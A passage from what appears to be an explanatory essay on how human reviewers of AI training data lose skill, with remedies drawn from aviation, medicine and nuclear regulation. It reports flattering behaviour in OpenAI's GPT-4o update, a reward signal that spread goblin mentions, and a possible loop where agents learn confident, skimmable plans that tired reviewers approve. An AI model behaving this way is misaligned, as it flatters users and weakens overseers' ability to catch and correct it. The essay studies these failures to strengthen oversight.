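An isolated mistake in the gold set would probably do little damage, because the reward model trained on human labels learns from all of them, and the many sound labels would outweigh one bad one. But a mistake that the annotators make consistently would pass all three judges, because they all depend on the annotators' labels. The first reward model was trained on those labels directly, the AI labellers were given them as examples, and the main reward model learned from the AI labellers.

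Liu and colleagues asked people to judge a random sample of the filter's decisions. The judges agreed with 86% of its decisions to keep a label and 92% of its decisions to reverse one, compared with 71% and 60% for a filter built from two older reward models. This is good evidence that the filter removes errors in the public data, but weaker evidence about the annotators' own habits, because judges who shared a habit would approve of its results.

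The researchers also tested each round on a separate set of human labels, but they used the scores only for reference, so a falling score would not have stopped the pipeline.

Skywork's models did very well on outside benchmarks, which provide the most independent check. Their main 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, almost nine times larger, averaged 73.8. One benchmark includes pairs that differ only by a few words that introduce a factual error, so a general failure to detect such errors would have shown up in the scores, but a fault confined to one topic might not. If one test question in 100 concerned medicine doses, reversing the reward model's choice on all of them would lower its score by at most one point.

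The pipeline works well with good annotators, and Liu and colleagues say its success relies heavily on them. They found fully automatic curation unsatisfactory.

### A small reward error that lasted for months

A carelessly chosen principle can do harm for a long time if nobody connects the effect with the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case where the effect was harmless. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Users complained about the model's manner, and a safety researcher asked colleagues to investigate the mentions of these creatures, but the numbers didn't seem alarming.

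ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures grew, and OpenAI found the cause only after releasing GPT-5.4. A reward signal meant to encourage the style of ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures, and it did so in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins.

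OpenAI had applied the reward only when training that personality, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. Answers that mentioned the creatures had also ended up in the training data for GPT-5.5, which started training before anyone found the cause. The company had to add an instruction to its coding tool telling the model to avoid mentioning them.

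The reward signal had the same role here as a principle that an AI labeller applies thousands of times. People noticed the oddity early and needed months to explain it, so skill loss was not the problem. The symptom was also easy to measure, because a program can count uses of the word "goblin". If a principle about reassuring users led a model to play down the risks of a medicine, there would be no such word to count. Someone would have to read the answers and know what was missing, and reviewers may lose the ability to do that.

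### When tired approval becomes a reward

Mistakes by reviewers could also change the model in ways that make reviewing harder. Mitchell and colleagues describe this possibility for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and ask a person to approve some of them. A tired reviewer may approve any plan with a fluent explanation, including one that an alert reviewer might study and refuse. If the developer treats approval as success and trains on it, the agent learns to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make careful checking less likely, so later approvals are even less reliable. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever what reviewers approve differs from what is correct.

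The same loop could operate among reviewers who compare answers, with the easier answer to approve winning more often as they tire. The evidence for its links is uneven:

| Link in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Supervising AI makes people check less carefully | Good for accepting suggested labels and missing rare errors, mixed for lasting loss of skill |
| People favour fluent or agreeable answers | Good for people in general, but a stronger preference among tired reviewers is conjecture |
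| Developers train on people's approval | Documented, for example at OpenAI |
| Training strengthens whatever the reward favours | Documented for flattery and for the goblins |
| The changed answers make people check even less carefully | Conjecture |

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential". They suggest testing for it by tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue.

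Researchers differ on whether AI feedback would break the loop. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* traces the problem to people's preferences and takes this as support for training on explicit rules or AI supervision. Mitchell and colleagues think using AI feedback further weakens human judgment as a source of correction. An AI labeller that follows written rules doesn't get tired, which removes one link in the loop. But it can still pick up reviewers' mistakes if it learns from human examples, as Skywork's did, and people still have to notice when the rules are wrong.

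### When good judgment has no authority

A laboratory can also overrule capable reviewers, as OpenAI did when it released the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it had trained partly on users' ratings. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It had no shortage of ratings, since ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, but if raters tend to favour agreement, more ratings only reinforce that preference in the model.

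Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests, safety evaluations that could block a launch, and a trial with a small number of users. Experienced model designers who knew the company's written rules for model behaviour also talked to the model, in sessions that staff called "vibe checks". These testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the other results were good, so the company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of their doubts alone.

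OpenAI launched the update on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and said that the testers had been noticing something its other measurements missed.

The doubts likely carried so little weight because the testers had no number to set against the good results, and each change in the update had also looked beneficial when tested separately. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that a release like this involves hundreds of signals, and says that "relying on qualitative judgments feels risky".

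The testers noticed something, but their judgment couldn't stop the launch, so more practice would not have changed the outcome. If the problem had been skill loss, they would probably have noticed nothing, and OpenAI would have had only good results. OpenAI responded by saying it would treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, and would act on qualitative warnings even when user trials looked good.

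Users cannot distinguish the two failures, because both produce the same flattering model. A laboratory can tell them apart only if it records what its reviewers said before the decision.

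## Ways to keep reviewers able to judge

The testers who doubted the flattering GPT-4o update formed their opinion by talking to the model themselves. Reviewers get less of this practice once an AI labeller handles the ordinary cases. A laboratory can restore some of the practice, change how it presents the AI's verdicts to reviewers, or try to rely less on human skill. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from other professions, so a laboratory that adopts one would have to test whether it works for its own staff.

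### Regular work on ordinary cases

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. She expected some managers to find this laughable, and said they would then have to provide simulator practice. A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, and a realistic one is needed only for learning fast, accurate reactions. Labelling doesn't depend on fast reactions, so reviewers could probably get enough practice by labelling old cases in their ordinary tool.

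Reviewers can get the equivalent of hands-on control by judging a random share of the cases that the AI labeller would otherwise settle, without seeing its verdicts. This is mainly meant to prevent skill decay, but it would also show new reviewers the ordinary answers they now miss. If these cases were mixed, unmarked, with the ones the labeller defers, all reviewers could compare the close calls with plainly good and plainly bad answers. Mitchell and colleagues list this kind of unaided practice among ways to support people who oversee AI agents.

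The team of three judges 300 deferred pairs out of 2,000 a day. Judging a random 5% of the other 1,700 would add 85 pairs, so the team would need a fourth person. Each of the four would then judge about 75 deferred and 21 ordinary pairs a day.

The random sample also lets reviewers audit labels that routing would not send to people. If the AI labeller were as accurate on these as the DeepMind fact-checker was on its confident cases, it would have mislabelled about seven of the 85 pairs. Someone still has to settle the disagreements, and telling reviewers the outcome gives them the feedback that Bainbridge thought necessary for learning.

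No study shows how much unaided work is enough. The Polish endoscopists' unaided detection rate fell even though they still did almost half of their later colonoscopies without AI. The Japanese doctors, who also worked both with and without AI, had no such fall. If AI use did cause the Polish fall, 5% unaided work might be far too little, unless those doctors needed to pay closer attention rather than practise more.

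### Preparing for faults nobody has seen

Bainbridge noted that simple pictures of a control panel could train operators to recognise some faults, if those faults were visible once the readings had settled. This training did not prepare them for unknown faults or teach them how to respond to a fault.

Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies. A trainer can simulate a rare event that the trainee knows nothing about, and the trainee practises working out what is happening from the information available. Operating procedures can't cover every possibility, and she found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

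A drill on wrong doses mostly teaches reviewers to look at doses. A drill in general strategy would give them an answer with no hint of what might be wrong with it, then ask them to show which claims they checked and why. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking people similar questions at important decisions, such as "what evidence would change your mind?"

This training is cheap, but there is little evidence that it works. In Casner's study, pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others. The training is also unlikely to eliminate automation bias. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that experts also follow a decision aid's wrong advice, and that training and instructions had not prevented this.

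### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

Having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's may do more than a warning. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this design, called pre-commitment, to stop people from anchoring on the first answer they see. They draw on *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that making people think before they accept a suggestion can reduce overreliance on AI.

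The New York annotators chose about twice as many of GPT-4's labels when they saw them first, which shows how much the order could matter. Pre-commitment keeps that influence out of a reviewer's first answer, but the reviewer can still abandon a sound judgment after seeing the AI's. The labelling tool should therefore save both answers. The first is suitable for a gold set, and comparing the two shows how many changes corrected a mistake and how many introduced one.

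Bainbridge described a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer help, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Pre-commitment deliberately requires the same double effort. Mitchell and colleagues also report early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

A laboratory can limit the burden of pre-commitment by using it only for audits. On deferred cases, it can show quotations from sources without the verdict, the form of help that worked for the DeepMind raters. Neither arrangement will help a reviewer who doesn't know what to look for, and a reviewer with a strict quota may enter a hasty first answer just to reach the next screen. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such quotas and not assigning oversight to anyone who benefits when the output passes. In post-training, that would mean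 that people whose release date depends on the labels don't audit them.

### Rotation and signs of fatigue

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, shared shifts and rotation, either between different tasks or between doing the same task with and without AI. Breaks help with lapses of attention, and Mackworth's participants recovered after half an hour away from the clock. Rotation into unaided work also gives reviewers practice. However, a reviewer who switches from medical answers to legal ones loses the sense of which mistakes are common that week. Alternating between aided and unaided work on the same subject avoids most of that loss.

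A laboratory could identify reviewers who need a break by looking for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or for disagreement with the AI that becomes rarer over time. Rarer disagreement may also mean that the AI labeller has improved. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to evaluate staff. Reviewers who know the tool times them can also leave a case open longer without reading it.

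### Seeded errors and Bainbridge's warning

When reviewers disagree with the AI less often, seeded errors, which are mistakes planted by the laboratory, help to show why. If reviewers still catch them, the labeller has probably improved. If they start to miss them, their checking has got worse. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed seeds to trigger a break, a rotation or retraining.

Suppose an auditor checks 500 labels a week and ten of them contain planted errors. If the auditor catches 60 of the 100 planted errors over ten weeks, their true detection rate for this kind of error is probably between 50% and 70%. If they also flag three genuine errors in that time, the sample probably contained about five, assuming the genuine errors were as easy to spot as the planted ones.

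Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often to keep its operator vigilant, because "the operator will then not trust the system". People often suggested raising the rate of signals artificially to overcome vigilance problems, and this was one way to do it. Her warning also applies to seeded labels, the errors a laboratory plants for reviewers to find. If the AI labeller makes one error in 1,000 labels and the laboratory plants one in 50, about 20 of every 21 errors that reviewers meet are artificial. Reviewers may conclude that the labeller is poor, or assume that any error they find is only a test.

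The laboratory can reduce this risk by telling reviewers that the queue contains planted errors, revealing each one after they have answered, and reporting the labeller's own error rate separately. Some distrust may even be useful. The sceptical participants in *Bias in the Loop* were more accurate than the others, although doubt was justified more often there than it would be with a good labeller. Too much distrust in a labelling queue produces false alarms, which waste time. In a plant, it could lead an operator to take over a process that was running properly.

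Gan and Gan caution that seeded errors measure only how well reviewers detect the kinds of error someone thought to plant. Real mistakes from the random unaided sample would be a good source of new errors to plant. The laboratory must also remove every planted label before training, or the reward model will learn from it.

### What nuclear regulators ask of operators

The rules for American reactor operators combine several of these remedies. According to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status, which is about 11% of a full-time job. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before they return.

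All operators take an operating test every year, and a written examination as part of a requalification programme that lasts no more than two years. They must also practise a list of events, on a simulator where necessary. They practise some every year, including loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and others every two years, including the malfunction of an automatic control system.

An operator can spend a shift in a steadily running plant without doing much by hand, so the minimum number of shifts probably maintains familiarity with the plant more than skill in an emergency, which the list of events covers. A laboratory that copied only the minimum hours could end up with reviewers who spent all those hours approving labels.

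Gan and Gan propose adapting three parts of these rules to people who check AI output: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular test and a supervised return. A version for reviewers of training data could also include the list of events:

| Reactor operators | Reviewers of training data |
|---|---|
| Minimum number of shifts each quarter | Minimum number of ordinary cases judged unaided each quarter |
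| Annual operating test | Regular unaided test on new cases with trusted labels |
| Practice on listed events, such as loss of coolant | Practice on listed faults, such as invented citations or an AI labeller that favours long answers |
| 40 supervised hours before returning | A qualified reviewer judges the same cases, and the returning reviewer's labels stay out of training until the two agree well enough |

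Gan and Gan would set the minimum by the share of errors that reviewers need to catch, not by hours. A newer part of the nuclear rules is also more flexible. Under eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, a plant designs its own programme for keeping operators proficient, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must approve it. Operators who fail or don't complete an examination come off duty until they have had remedial training and passed a retake. This approach would suit laboratories, because nobody knows how many unaided cases a reviewer needs. But it needs a regulator to judge the plan and a test that can show whether the plan works.

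### Testing reviewers with and without the AI

Gan and Gan describe such a test. For a labelling team, it could work like this:

1. The laboratory names the error that reviewers must catch, such as a wrong maximum dose.
2. It collects cases that the reviewers have never seen and that independent experts have already judged, some with the error and some without. If natural examples are too rare, it plants the error in answers that experts have verified.
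3. Reviewers judge one set of cases without the AI labeller and a comparable set with it. The laboratory records both misses and false alarms.
4. It scores the AI labeller alone on the same cases.

The results go into the same formula that Gan and Gan use in their model, which adds the d′² values of independent sources of evidence. Suppose reviewers have a d′ of 1.65 alone and the AI labeller has 2.5. The squares are about 2.7 and 6.25, which add up to about 9, so together they should reach a d′ of about 3. If reviewers using the AI score only 2.5, they are doing no better than the AI would alone. They may be deferring to it, or they may notice only what it already detects. The test can't separate the effects of these two problems. Part of the shortfall may also come from a display that shows only "pass" or "fail" and not how confident the AI was.

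A single test is not very precise. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, d′ has a standard error of about 0.25 for a reviewer who catches half of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound cases. At the same false-alarm rate, that reviewer's true detection rate could plausibly be from about 31% to 69%. That rate would have to fall from 50% to about 25% before a second test of the same size clearly showed a decline. Averaging over ten reviewers, each with different cases, would reveal a fall to about 41%. Using 400 sound cases instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.16, and sound cases are easier to find than faulty ones.

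The test would take each reviewer less than seven hours, at a minute per case for 200 cases without the AI and 200 with it. Preparing the cases takes more work, because experts have to judge each one and the laboratory can't reuse a case with anyone who has seen it.

A laboratory can also test the AI labeller repeatedly on cases from current work, since a drop in its score could reveal a silent failure that reviewers have missed. To learn whether the AI labeller causes reviewers to lose skill, Gan and Gan recommend introducing a checking tool to different teams in random order and testing everyone before and after. A laboratory could also give extra training to randomly chosen teams to see whether it prevents the loss.

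### Managing with less human skill

A laboratory may not need to preserve as much skill if another safeguard is available in time. Gan and Gan say the necessary reserve can then be small, or even zero, and that their model gives no general reason to maximise the human share of the work.

One option is to pause the training run. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it was simple and cheap, and pausing a training run is easier than stopping an aircraft in flight, although it leaves expensive computers idle. Pausing helps only if someone knows there is a problem. Bainbridge noted that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it, and argued that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A laboratory could make an AI labeller's failures more obvious with a fixed rule. For instance, if the labeller's score on fresh gold cases about medicine fell below a set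 level, every medical case would go to people until someone found the cause.

Reviewers could also escalate more of the labels they check, accepting more false alarms. For people who lose the intermediate checker in Gan and Gan's simulation, wrongly flagging 20% of sound cases instead of 5% raises detection from 50.0% to 78.9%. In an audit of 500 sound labels, that would mean 100 false alarms instead of 25. Catching 90% of errors would take about half as much skill at the 20% false-alarm rate as at the 5% rate. Catching 99% at the 20% rate would still take about four times as much skill as those people have, so extra false alarms can't fully replace skill when the target is that high.

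A second AI labeller costs much less than a team of reviewers and doesn't get tired. It is useful mainly if it makes different mistakes from the first, and the overlap among the nine AI judges described earlier suggests that another language model often won't. A program that runs code or looks up citations is more independent because it uses different evidence, but it can check only some kinds of label.

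### Whether AI review will outgrow human review

Some people would say that these remedies preserve a skill that laboratories will soon not need. The fact-checking AI in the DeepMind study was already more accurate than people on the sentences where it was confident. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article that argues for preserving human skill, reports that human experts answer about 65% of questions correctly on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science. The strongest GPT-4 baseline scored 39% in late 2023, and the leading model in 2026 scores about 94%, though the article concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Even so, a laboratory might catch more errors by spending money on better AI checks than on training reviewers. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the best checker missed the fewest errors on average, although its people were the least skilled.

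Mitchell and colleagues respond to a stronger version of this view, that training AI systems to behave well makes human oversight obsolete. They reply that this view depends on future abilities nobody has demonstrated, and that safety frameworks and regulations require oversight now. They add that a perfect agent is neither realistic nor desirable, because people can have conflicting needs. Their reply applies better to agents that act in the world than to labelling, since an AI reviewer can do better than a person without being perfect.

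They also consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that users evaluate what a search engine returns but have to authorise what an agent does. Again, reviewers of labels are closer to search engine users. The Norwegian and Japanese colonoscopy results are also compatible with adaptation.

Errors that the AI labeller and the AI reviewer share are the harder problem for AI review. The test with and without the AI could settle part of the dispute. If people using the AI consistently did no better than the AI alone on a kind of error, their review would add nothing there, and the laboratory could spend the money elsewhere. The result would apply only to the errors in the test, and the laboratory would need to repeat the test for new subjects and new models. It would also need trusted labels for the test cases, and where a program or a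 database can't supply them, someone still has to be able to judge without the AI.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to interpret the output, override it and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

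The two articles leave open how overseers should stay competent, and they may also be hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional testing methods can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address how a system's design and the setting in which people use it cause automation bias. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, organisations often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. The World Economic Forum article proposes that the rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system, and a test of unaided judgment could help to show this.

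These duties are not yet in force. According to the European Commission, they will apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that recent amendments postponed that date from August 2026 and moved the date for systems under Annex I to August 2028.

Articles 14 and 26 probably don't reach most people who supervise training data. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a system on the market or into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads this exclusion as covering post-training techniques that improve a base model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight more broadly, including a "systemic" layer in which developers watch a system's results over time and retrain it when necessary. By that definition,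 an auditor of AI labels could be an overseer, even if the law doesn't treat them as one.

How the Act treats the AI labeller itself is less clear. Apollo Research also argues that the Act may apply once a company deploys a system internally, and a laboratory that uses an AI labeller every day to produce training data could be said to do this. But Articles 14 and 26 would apply only if the labeller counted as high-risk, and scoring answers for training is not much like high-risk uses such as ranking job applicants.
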